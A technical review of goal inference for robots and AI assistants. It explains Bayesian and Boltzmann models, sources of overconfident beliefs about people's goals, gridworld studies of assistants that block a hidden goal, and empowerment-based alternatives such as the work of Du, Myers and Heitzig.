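# Overconfident Beliefs About Other People's Goals, and the Options an Agent Destroys by Acting on Them

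## How an agent uses its guesses about what other people want

Robots and software assistants now work among people who are pursuing their own goals. A robot that fetches supplies for a nurse shares the corridor with patients, and an assistant that runs one manager's calendar books meeting rooms that the rest of the office also uses. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how such a calendar assistant can keep reserving the scarce rooms until colleagues struggle to coordinate their own work, even though nobody designed it to obstruct them.

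To avoid destroying options that other people need, an agent needs some idea of what they are trying to do. Working this out from their behaviour is called goal inference, or goal recognition. The usual methods return a probability for each goal a person might have. An agent using these methods can become almost certain of a goal the person does not have and, because of that belief, take away what the person needed.

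Designers normally give an agent one objective, which leaves out most of the world. In a stock example, a robot breaks a vase because it stands on the robot's shortest route. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposes including other people's interests in the agent's own reward. In the simplest version, the agent maximises α₁ times its own reward plus α₂ times the value, for others, of the state in which it leaves the world. The paper calls α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". The agent ignores everyone else if α₂ is zero, and its own reward if α₁ is zero. In one of the paper's examples, an agent carries a tool around for its whole shift, although it stopped needing the tool long ago. A caring agent would weigh the effort of returning the tool against the work that others cannot do without it.

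A considerate agent has its own task and also gives weight to how its actions affect other people's ability to reach their goals. These people are often bystanders, who share the environment but whom the agent has no instruction to help. The agent can damage their options, meaning the things they can still bring about from the present state.

The value of a state "for others" depends on what the others want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent already has probabilities over this and leave open where they come from. The agent could ask people, but conversation is not always possible, and Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* that a plain answer settles little. For example, someone who asks for oatmeal has not said whether to make it with milk or water. The agent therefore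 tries to learn what people want by watching what they do.

### From footsteps to probabilities

Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, give a standard formal statement of the problem. The agent starts with a goal set, the list of goals it thinks the person might have, and a prior, which is a probability for each goal before any observation. It also needs a likelihood: the probability that its model gives to an observed action if the person has a certain goal. Bayes' rule combines them:

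P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

The sign ∝ means that the agent computes the right-hand side for every goal on the list and then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the goal posterior.

In the example used throughout, a robot must leave a cart in front of one of three doors, A, B or C, while a colleague walks through the room. The robot's model includes only A and B as the colleague's possible goals, at 50% each, so the robot treats blocking C as harmless. Each step the colleague takes looks either "toward A" or "toward B". If the goal is A, the model gives a step toward A a probability of 2/3 and a step toward B a probability of 1/3. If the goal is B, these probabilities are reversed.

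The colleague takes one step toward A. For A the product is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and for B it is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. These add up to 1/2, so rescaling them to sum to 1 doubles each. The probability of A rises from 50% to 67%, and the probability of B falls to 33%.

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Divide the rule for A by the rule for B, take logarithms, and it becomes a sum:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

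Here the old log-odds are 0 and the step adds ln 2, about 0.69. A step toward B would subtract the same amount. An action that is equally probable under both goals adds nothing. This is a problem in kitchens, where, as Ghose and colleagues note, pancakes and muffins both begin with mixing batter. Their cooking robot starts with a finite list of equally likely dishes, updates the probabilities after every human action and assumes that the person never switches goals midway. It also tries to steer the person toward points where different dishes require different next actions. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) keeps this Bayesian scheme but takes the likelihood from a language model, which generates plausible actions for each candidate goal. The system then compares these with what the person did.

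### The Boltzmann model

The 2/3 and 1/3 above are simply stipulated. In practice many systems compute such numbers from the Boltzmann model, which makes better actions exponentially more probable:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The parameter β, or model confidence, sets how sharply the model favours good actions. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the person wants. As β grows without limit, the probability that the person takes the best available action approaches 1. If a step toward the right door is worth one unit more than a step toward the wrong one, the robot's 2-to-1 ratio corresponds to β = 0.69. With β = 3, the ratio would be about 20 to 1, and the same single step would take the robot from 50% to 95%. The colleague behaves identically in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the robot's assumption about how reliably people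 walk toward the door they want.

*Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Tung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that guesses which object a joystick user is reaching for. The log-odds between two goals equal β times the difference in their costs, plus the log of the prior odds. The arm uses β = 5 and commits to an object once its probability passes 0.9. If two objects start out equally likely, a probability of 0.9 requires log-odds of 2.2, which the arm reaches when the costs differ by 0.44. At β = 1, they would have to differ by 2.2.

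Designers can fit β to data. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) obtained β = 10 from 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. A value fitted for one system does not carry over to another, because β depends on the units in which the designer measures cost.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews the reasons for the model's popularity. One is that it is the maximum-entropy distribution consistent with certain features of observed behaviour, meaning that it assumes as little as possible beyond those features. But other models of noisy choice are also plausible, and the paper argues that inferring people's values accurately requires richer models of their limits. The weakness matters here because β describes only how much people scatter around the best action, and cannot describe a person who is reliably wrong in one direction.

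### A threshold at one per cent

Now the robot has to put the cart somewhere. Door B is the nearest, and leaving the cart there saves the robot 1 unit of effort compared with A or C. If B is the colleague's goal, blocking it costs the colleague 100 units. Door C is the robot's safe choice, because it thinks nobody wants C. An agent that weighs its own costs and the colleague's equally will therefore block B when

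1 > 100 × P(B), that is, when P(B) is below 1%.

After one step toward A, P(B) is 33%, so the robot leaves B alone. Seven steps toward A in a row would bring P(B) down to 1 in 129, just under the 1% threshold. With unequal coefficients, the threshold becomes α₁/(100 × α₂), so doubling α₂, the weight on the colleague, lowers it to 0.5%.

This makes some errors much more harmful than others. If the robot computes a 50% probability of B when the right figure is 40%, it is off by ten points but still acts correctly. If it computes 0.5% when the right figure is 3%, it is off by only two and a half points, but it blocks the door, accepting an expected loss of 3 to save 1.

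An error of that size is easy to make. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were writing about catastrophic risks such as accidents in particle physics, but their argument applies to any very low estimate. A calculation gives the probability of an event if the reasoning behind the calculation is sound. The probability one should act on also includes the case in which it is not:

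P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose the robot's model assigns B a probability of 0.5%, there is a 5% chance that the model misdescribes the colleague, and B has a 50% probability if it does. The total probability of B is then about 3%, three times the threshold. The same correction leaves an estimate of 50% unchanged. Ord and colleagues observe that the possibility of a flawed argument has a large effect only when the estimate is extreme. A considerate agent would take a harmful action only on the basis of an extreme estimate.

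### Where false certainty comes from

The robot's model of the colleague can be wrong in a way that no amount of updating reveals. A model is misspecified when the true process behind a person's behaviour matches none of the hypotheses the agent considers. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* why tracking uncertainty does not protect against this. The usual methods treat human behaviour as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without testing whether any of them is. Under Bayes' rule, the probabilities of those hypotheses always add up to 100%, however badly they all fit.

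An agent can become overconfident about a person's goals by using a wrong likelihood, meaning a wrong model of how the person's goals lead to actions. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that had the correct model of a person's irrationality with robots that assumed Boltzmann behaviour whatever the irrationality was. The harm from the wrong assumption greatly outweighed the differences that the various irrationalities made by themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person in a grid world walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a more valuable one. A robot that assumes Boltzmann behaviour takes the person to have weighed both rewards, and infers that the nearer one cannot be much worse.

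A goal set or prior can also be too narrow. Door C has probability zero in the robot's model, so under Bayes' rule it stays at zero whatever the colleague does next. Raising the caring coefficient doesn't help, because it multiplies the same zero. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* that most work in the field still assumes a fixed list of goals, although the same kitchen ingredients could make countless dishes. Their system uses a language model to propose candidate goals and revise them as the person acts. This lengthens the list, but a goal the language model never proposes still has probability zero.

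Priors get less attention than likelihoods. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier Bayesian models usually made all goals equally likely at the start. But their own participants, shown a box-pushing puzzle with one solvable goal and one unsolvable one, favoured the solvable goal in 61% of answers before seeing any move. Evidence can correct a misplaced prior if the true goal starts with a probability above zero, though at 1 in 1,000 that goal needs ten clear steps in its favour just to reach even odds.

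The remaining fault is to count dependent evidence as independent. Multiplying one likelihood per step is correct only if the steps are independent given the goal. Suppose the colleague walks around a table and, for that one reason, takes seven steps in a row toward A. The robot adds up seven weights of 0.69, and its estimate of P(B) falls below the threshold for blocking B. But the seven steps together provide only about as much evidence as one, so P(B) should still be near 33%.

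*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, gives a simple formula for discounting correlated observations. If n observations all have correlation ρ with one another, they carry as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten observations with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count for fewer than two independent ones. In robot perception, *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) treats repeated looks at an object from nearly the same spot as correlated, and gives them more weight as the viewpoints move apart. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a tutorial on a robot architecture built from linked estimators, warns that information from one source can reach an estimator by two paths and be counted twice. Cautious ways of combining the estimates prevent this, but they also discard some genuine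 information.

These faults can be hard to tell apart in a running system. Bobu and colleagues built a method that detects when nothing on the list explains a person's behaviour, but they concede that it cannot distinguish a list that is too short from an incorrect Boltzmann model.

### Wrong beliefs and acts that last

An outside observer can check whether an agent's confidence is justified by measuring its calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated agent gives goals a 90% probability, nine in ten of them are correct. Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026), in *When to Act*, tested the calibration of a system that predicts a person's next kitchen action, such as reaching or pouring, from gaze, hand movements and the scene. Its top guess was right about 40% of the time, and its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 0.40 on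 average. Rescaling the confidence using held-out data cut that gap to 0.04. The accuracy of the guesses hardly changed, because rescaling adjusts the system's confidence without changing its predictions.

The intended use is a wearable device that supports people with tremor. It acts only above a confidence threshold, because a mistaken push could throw the user off balance, while a missed assist leaves the device following along. Gaus and colleagues show that the share of correct assists cannot fall below the threshold minus the calibration error in that range. This guarantee is useful for many purposes but too loose for the cart. A robot that blocks B at 99% confidence in A, with a calibration error of 0.04, is guaranteed to be right only 95% of the time. B could be the true goal in one case out of twenty, five times the error rate at which blocking B is still worth the risk.

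Whether a wrong belief does any damage depends on how the agent has acted on it. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 196 people work with virtual robots on sets of small on-screen tasks. One robot inferred the person's next target from movement, using Bayes' rule and a Boltzmann model, and its belief was wrong about 27% of the time. Teams with this robot still finished 0.47 seconds faster on average than teams whose robot waited until the person had reached the target. The robot could re-plan as the person moved, so most mistakes led to a short detour.

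An agent commits prematurely when it acts on one inferred goal before the evidence justifies it, in a way that it cannot easily undo. If the robot is still holding the cart when the colleague turns toward B, it loses a few seconds, but if it has set the brake and driven off, the door will stay blocked even after the next step corrects the posterior. The 1% rule ignores this difference because it compares blocking B now with never blocking it and gives no value to waiting for another step.

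## An assistant that blocks a goal missing from its list

The cart robot could learn of its mistake from the colleague's next step, even if too late to free the door. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) describes a simulation in which the assistant's mistake also stops the person from taking any further steps, so the assistant never learns of it.

A simulated person stood on a grid, surrounded by blocks too heavy for them to move. An assistant could slide any block to a free neighbouring square. It knew where the person and the blocks were, but not which square the person was trying to reach. The person moved greedily towards that square whenever the way was open. The assistant's whole task was to help this person, whereas the colleague in the cart example was a bystander.

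Du and colleagues compared several assistants. One used goal inference, with squares of the grid as the candidate goals. The small goal set had two squares, and in one condition neither was the true goal. The large set had every square, so it always included the true goal. Another assistant had no list of goals and tried to increase the person's empowerment, which is roughly the number of different situations the person can bring about.

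In one layout, two blocks trapped the person in a corner. In the other, the person stood in the centre with a block on each of the four sides. The 100 trials used randomly chosen goals, and a trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
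| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal included | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

With a short, correct list, goal inference always succeeded and was faster than empowerment. In the centre, removing the true goal from the list cut its success rate almost in half. The corner results were much better, perhaps because the assistant had to find room for only two blocks. With 100 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so chance could easily explain the difference between 55% and 50%, but not the drop from 100%.

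The step averages leave out failed trials, so assistants that often failed look fast. Empowerment needed 2.2 more steps in the centre than goal inference with the right list, and 0.9 more in the corner. Whether it is worth the extra steps depends on how often the list is wrong. If a failed trial counts as 1,000 steps, goal inference with the true goal missing averages about 450 steps in the centre, and empowerment is the better choice there if the list lacks the true goal in more than one in 200 cases. If a failed trial counts as only 100 steps, the threshold is about one in 20.

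### How the assistant gets stuck

Suppose the true goal is missing from the short list. The person starts with no free square to step into, so the assistant has to move a block to another square before it can learn much from their movements. Covering a square that is not on the list looks harmless to the assistant, as blocking door C did to the cart robot. Sometimes that square is the goal, and the person walks to the square next to it and stops because they cannot get any closer.

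From then on, the person stands still. This gives the assistant no evidence for one candidate goal over another, so its probabilities don't change. It leaves the block in place, and the person keeps waiting. Du and colleagues call this an infinite loop, which ends only at the 1,000-step limit.

Anyone who saw a person stand beside a block for 900 steps would guess that they wanted what was under it. The assistant could draw the same conclusion if its model made waiting probable when a block covers the goal and improbable otherwise. But if the true goal is missing from the assistant's list, improving the model this way cannot lead the assistant to it. The assistant could at most notice that neither of its candidates explains the waiting.

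### Doubt that does not affect the action

The result for the large set is harder to explain by false certainty, because the true goal was on the list with a probability above zero. The person still reached it in only half of the centre trials. Du and colleagues attribute the failures to an assistant that is either mistaken or uncertain about the goal. Uncertainty is the more likely explanation when every square is a candidate and the person has barely moved.

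Suppose 24 squares are equally likely to be the goal, about 4% each. The cart robot would not block a door that had a 4% chance of being the goal, because its threshold was 1%. An assistant that works only towards the most likely square doesn't check the other squares against a threshold. It clears a path to one square, puts the block down on another, and ignores the 4% chance that this ruins the trial. A longer list gives the true goal some probability, but this protects the person only if the assistant considers that probability when choosing where to put the block.

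On a small grid, almost any free square might be the goal, so the assistant cannot entirely avoid the risk of covering it with the block. But once the person has stopped beside the block, the assistant can slide it away in a step or two. If there is a 4% chance that the goal is underneath and nearly 1,000 steps remain, the move saves about 40 steps on average.

An assistant can avoid this failure even when there are too many possible goals to list. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant trained to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the probability of each type of block at each location, rather than listing whole houses. The network also predicts what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate the results of its possible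 actions before choosing one. It gains a point for a correct block and loses a point for a wrong one, so placing a block immediately raises its expected score only if the block is more likely to be right than wrong.

In a study with human players, this assistant significantly reduced the number of building actions people needed. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a system trained to imitate one. Laidlaw and colleagues also report that a standard learning algorithm, which did not separate prediction from planning, learned to build almost nothing under the same uncertainty because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost points.

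The players could also undo the assistant's work, which the person on the grid could not do because only the assistant could move blocks there. When the assistant built the walls of a house too high, a player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant inferred the right height and broke the others. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether better planning or the chance to correct mistakes mattered more.

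### Empowerment

The assistant that never failed in the gridworld did not estimate goals at all. Empowerment measures how much a person's own actions can influence their future states. Du and colleagues use the standard definition:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S | s), where I(A; S | s) = H(S | s) − H(S | A, s)

Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of actions of fixed length, and S is the state after those actions. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, usually in bits. The first entropy is large if the person could end up in many states. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known, for example because the floor is slippery. The difference, called mutual information, measures how much the actions determine the final state. The maximum is taken over all the ways the person might choose their actions, so empowerment measures what they could do rather than what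 they will do.

If every action has only one possible result, the second entropy is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the person can reach. This made empowerment easy to calculate in the gridworld. Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 trajectories, counted the distinct final arrangements of person and blocks, and took the logarithm of that count. The assistant assumed only that the person could step into any free neighbouring square.

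This measure also breaks the infinite loop. A block next to the person reduces the number of squares they can reach, so the assistant gains by moving it, whatever lies underneath. The same reasoning applies to another of the paper's examples, in which a robot stands in front of several doors. A robot that infers the person's goal guesses that they want door B when they want C. An empowerment-based robot opens both. It leaves door A shut because the person cannot fit through it, and door D because it leads to the same place as C.

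The cart example shows what an assistant loses by ignoring goals. With three free doors, the colleague's empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Blocking any one of them with the cart reduces it to 1 bit. Since the loss is 0.58 bits whichever door it blocks, the robot chooses by its own convenience and blocks B, the nearest, even if the colleague has already taken ten steps toward B. If the colleague wants C, the goal missing from the inferring robot's list, they can still reach it. In the gridworld, the assistant could keep moving the blocks, so it rarely had to make such a choice.

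For larger problems, Du and colleagues replaced empowerment with a stand-in that takes less computation, the variance of the final states in a sample of random trajectories. On the grid, the stand-in succeeded 99% of the time in the corner and 100% in the centre, though it needed more steps, and its one failure came from blocking the goal. They then tested it with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot shared the controls without knowing where the site was. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one whose reward included the empowerment term. The term made the craft more stable, but some players noticed that they had less control over the sideways thrusters. When the designers gave the term too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing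 would have left the craft with few places it could still reach.

### Why help without inferring goals?

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest early case for this approach. People may act against their own goals, not know what their goals are, or change them, and an assistant that optimises a slightly wrong version of those goals can do serious harm. An empowerment-based assistant needs to know only which actions the person takes and their results. The paper compares such an assistant to a good parent, who tries to leave a child able to make important decisions and does not choose the outcome for them.

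Their method uses a variant called effective empowerment. It measures the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state, given how the person and the assistant actually behave, and adds this up over time. Leaving out the maximum makes the quantity easier to learn from experience. Myers and colleagues also prove a link to what people want. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

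√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where β is the person's model confidence and e is about 2.718. Increasing effective empowerment therefore raises a minimum below which the person's average reward cannot fall.

The proof assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann model, although the method does not require this. The result averages over all the reward functions the person might have, treating them as equally likely, so it guarantees nothing about the goal this particular person has today. The proof also assumes that the person can reach every state given unlimited time. This excludes the most worrying case, in which the assistant permanently removes an option.

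Myers and colleagues repeated the gridworld experiment with five, seven and ten blocks. Their method did well, but the original empowerment method from 2020 did worse than an assistant that moved at random, and goal inference failed on all but the easiest grid. The perfect scores of 2020 did not carry over to more crowded grids. In a cramped kitchen in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, the new method scored 91 points, compared with 69 for a random assistant, 39 for one that inferred the partner's rewards, and 5 for the 2020 method. All the partners were simulated.

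The same paper raises an objection to its own approach. Some goals require a person to give up options. Having a child limits where a family can go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to stop people from having children for that reason. The hovering copilot is a small example of this problem, since landing is the purpose of the game but ends the player's freedom to steer. Marriage, a mortgage and a signed contract also limit a person's later options. To tell a valuable commitment from a harmful restriction, an assistant needs some idea of what the person wants, which this approach was designed to do without.

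### Later work on goal-free assistance

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. A programmer who types routine code has little influence over what comes next, because anyone could have predicted it. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. The researchers cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the following text was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest stretch of that text whose total probability stayed above a threshold.

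In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a fixed maximum length. The assistant made 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained version, and its suggestions were about half as long. Programmers accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Each participant worked on one of two competition-style problems, so the study is weak evidence about ordinary software projects. The method depends on a language model's predictions of what the person is about to write. If the model is overconfident, the assistant's suggestions will continue past the point where they should have stopped, although a programmer can reject a bad suggestion more easily than the person on the grid could move a block.

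*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* questioned empowerment as a measure, finding that increasing it for one person can reduce it for a bystander. The gridworld also suited empowerment unusually well. Any square could be the goal, so counting reachable squares was almost the same as counting reachable goals.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that a person can have high empowerment and still be unable to achieve any of their possible goals. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three time steps, and a robot decides which of the person's controls work. The robot can block the goals and activate seven switches that are irrelevant to them. The person can then flip one switch or do nothing at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories,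 or 9 bits of empowerment. Or the robot can freeze the switches and open the way to the goals. The person can then reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore activates the switches and blocks all four goals.

The result applies to the methods of Du and Myers whenever a person can control more things than they could have as goals. It shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal, so none of the person's influence was useless. Even in these environments, the ranking of states by empowerment only partly matched their ranking by how well people could attain their goals, with a rank correlation of 0.58.

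Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose measuring goal attainment directly. For each possible goal g, the robot estimates C(g), the probability that the person would achieve g if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals, and ζ is a number above 1, for which they suggest 2. Seven useless switches add nothing to this sum. Their list of goals must also cover every possible state of the world, so that no outcome lacks a goal that includes it.

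Because C(g) depends on how people actually behave, the measure accounts for human error. If a person chooses among k options according to the Boltzmann model, more options also mean more chances to pick the wrong one. With ζ = 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, or roughly six at β = 2, whereas a robot that maximises ordinary empowerment would offer as many as it could. The measure can also justify asking for confirmation. In one example, the person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the robot asks once before carrying out an order that ends the interaction. An empowerment maximiser has no reason to ask, since its measure doesn't account for mistakes.

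Du and colleagues had suggested combining the two approaches, and Heitzig and Potham describe one way to do it. The robot starts by giving every possible goal equal weight, then shifts the weights as it watches the person. It stays close to goal-free assistance if it updates slowly and becomes an ordinary goal-inferring assistant if it updates quickly. Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested this with people. They also warn that even the goal-free version needs a model of how a person would pursue each goal, and that an inaccurate model could make the robot overestimate how much people can achieve.

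## Goal recognisers watching people who plan badly

Even with a complete list of goals, the gridworld assistant could still infer the wrong goal if its likelihood were wrong. When a person forgets a key or sets off in the wrong direction, the assistant can lower the probability of their actual goal towards zero.

### Scoring a goal by wasted effort

Recognisers built on planning software judge a goal by how much effort the person would be wasting if they wanted it. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, gave the standard formula. Their previous method kept a goal only if the observed actions fitted an optimal plan for it, so a single unnecessary step could eliminate every goal. The 2010 method ranks the goals instead. For each goal G, a planning program finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O and the cheapest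 plan that does not. The difference between their costs determines the likelihood:

Δ = cost(G with O) − cost(G without O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal. The cost of the best plan of any kind can usually replace the second cost. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) shows that, in path planning, a simpler formula gives identical results under all but one set of conditions. A goal is therefore more probable the closer the observed path's cost is to that of the best path to it.

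Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the method with a walker who takes an indirect route to one of six goals on a grid. Their old method would have ruled out all six. The new one ranks three wrong goals highest at first, then two goals, one of them new, and ranks the right goal alone at the top only after 11 steps. They also tested it in six planning domains, from stacking blocks to breaking into computer servers. With an optimal planner, the true goal was always among those the recogniser ranked highest once it had half of the actions. But in four of the six domains the actions came from optimal plans, so the tests are weak evidence about people who plan badly.

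### A detour that raises confidence

A recogniser's confidence should fall when someone behaves erratically. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, prove that with the 2010 formula it rises if the person wastes the same effort whichever goal they have.

In the cart example, suppose the colleague enters 10 steps from door A and 10 steps from door B, and β = 1. They take one step that brings them closer to A and farther from B. Going on to A would take 10 steps in all and going to B would take 12, so Δ is 0 for A and 2 for B. The likelihoods are 0.50 and 0.12, which gives A a probability of 81%. Now the colleague walks in a small circle of four steps and ends up on the same square. Δ rises to 4 for A and 6 for B, the likelihoods fall to 0.018 and 0.0025, and the probability of A rises to 88%, even though the circle gave the robot no information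 about the doors.

This happens because the 1 in the denominator limits the score of a goal that fits well, which narrows its lead over the others. When every goal fits badly, the limit has little effect, so the best-fitting goal has a wider lead.

Another formula, by Vered and colleagues, can rank the wrong goal first. It divides the length of the shortest path to a goal by the length of the shortest path that includes the observed steps. Suppose one door is 5 steps away and another is 20, and the person wastes 10 steps before heading for either. The scores are 5/15 and 20/30, so the formula rates the farther door twice as likely only because it is farther away.

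Masters and Sardina make two changes. They remove the 1, so that equal waste cancels out, and they let the person's efficiency determine β. Their rationality measure is

RM = the highest value, over all goals, of (cost of the best path) / (cost of the best path that includes the observed steps)

and the new formula is

P(G | O) ∝ P(G) × e^(−βΔ), with β = RM^γ

where γ is a positive constant that controls how quickly confidence falls. RM stays at 1 while the path is efficient for at least one goal. In the cart example, with γ = 2, the probability of A is 88% after the first step. After the circle, RM is 10/14, β is 0.51, and the probability of A drops to 74%.

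Their tests use paths they drew on a grid with three goals. One walker starts out efficiently towards goal 1 and then zigzags. The table gives the probability of each goal, in per cent, at five points along the walk.

| Point | 2010 formula, β = 1 | New formula | β in the new formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96.9 / 3.0 / 0.03 | 98.4 / 1.6 / 0.01 | 1 |
| Second | 0.08 / 1.6 / 98.4 | 12.7 / 24.6 / 62.8 | 0.23 |
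| Third | 33.7 / 60.5 / 5.8 | 35.1 / 38.9 / 25.0 | 0.17 |
| Fourth | 99.5 / 0.5 / under 0.01 | 60.2 / 26.7 / 13.1 | 0.15 |
| Fifth | 2.0 / 37.3 / 60.7 | 28.9 / 35.1 / 36.4 | 0.07 |

Under the 2010 formula, each of the three goals falls below the cart robot's 1% threshold at some point in this walk, but under the new formula only goal 3 falls below it, at the first point.

That exception is serious for a considerate agent. At the first point the walk still looks efficient, so β is 1 and the new formula gives slightly more confident estimates than the old one. The measure reflects wasted effort only after it has happened, and by then the robot may have parked the cart. The new formula also ranks the goals in the same order as the old one, so a robot that always acts on the likeliest goal would behave as before.

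The test shows that confidence falls as intended, but it does not show whether the probabilities are calibrated, because the zigzagging walker had no stated destination. Masters and Sardina extended their work on irrational behaviour in 2021.

### Inefficient motion can be easy to read

Lowering confidence whenever someone acts inefficiently assumes that inefficient behaviour is less informative. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) re-examines an experiment by Berkovitz and Parush that suggests otherwise. Thirty people watched a robot arm move towards one of two targets and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which. The arm followed 14 trajectories, seven to each target, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve. People tended to answer fastest when the arm stayed farthest from the other target, which meant the straight line for one target and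 the most curved, least efficient trajectory for the other.

The paper tested several recognisers on simulated versions of these movements. The methods of Ramírez and Geffner, Vered and colleagues, and Masters and Sardina all identified the right target at identical times, and those times explained 39% of the variation in people's response times. A model that also compared each movement with a library of known trajectories explained 69%.

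The paper's explanation is that participants remembered earlier trials and hesitated when a movement resembled one that had led to the other target. This is a conjecture, since the experiment was not designed to test it. The task was also simple, but the results do show that a detour can identify a goal quickly if the observer knows what sort of detour to expect.

### A model of limited planning

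Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, include planning mistakes in the likelihood. They note that even 18-month-old infants offer help to adults whose plans have failed. A cost-based recogniser cannot identify the intended goal if the failure is permanent. Once the person has put their goal out of reach, the cost of reaching it is infinite, so its likelihood is exactly zero. Adjusting the rationality measure, β, does not help, because infinity multiplied by any positive β is still infinity.

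The model assumes that people look only a limited distance ahead. The simulated person explores possible next moves, favouring those that seem to lead towards the goal, and stops after a random number of them. They carry out the partial plan they found, then search again from wherever they end up. They can easily use a key on the nearest door without noticing that they will need it later.

The recogniser, sequential inverse plan search, runs this model in reverse to infer goals from actions. It keeps a collection of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a plan the person might be following. When it observes an action, it extends any plans that have run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action. It occasionally discards the weakest hypotheses, copies the stronger ones, and tries new goals and plans. The total weight on each goal gives its probability. Because it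 extends plans only when needed, it does not have to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested a recogniser based on a planning model in a maze with three coloured gems, where each key can be used only once. In one example, the simulated person picks up a key, walks on, and then turns back for a second key needed to reach the blue gem. The recogniser rates the yellow gem most likely after the first key and switches to blue when the person turns back. A recogniser based on the Boltzmann model still gives yellow a high probability, because it treats each action as a separate noisy choice and so counts undoing earlier steps as a fairly ordinary mistake. In a planning model, the return has to be explained by a plan.

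Human observers made nearly the same judgements as the planning model in this example, with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.80 for the Boltzmann model. Over ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.51. Only eight people took part in this pilot study, and the researchers had designed the paths to contain notable mistakes. The correlations also measure how closely a recogniser's judgements match people's, not how often it is right.

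The planning model had a smaller advantage in accuracy. Halfway through simulated paths in the maze, it ranked the true goal first 74% of the time, compared with 60% for the Boltzmann model. Three-quarters of the way through, the planning model was still at 74%, while the Boltzmann model had reached 80%. The Boltzmann model had an unfair advantage, since it received the observed paths beforehand to help compute its probabilities. On the other hand, the inefficient paths in the data came from the same planning model that the new recogniser assumed.

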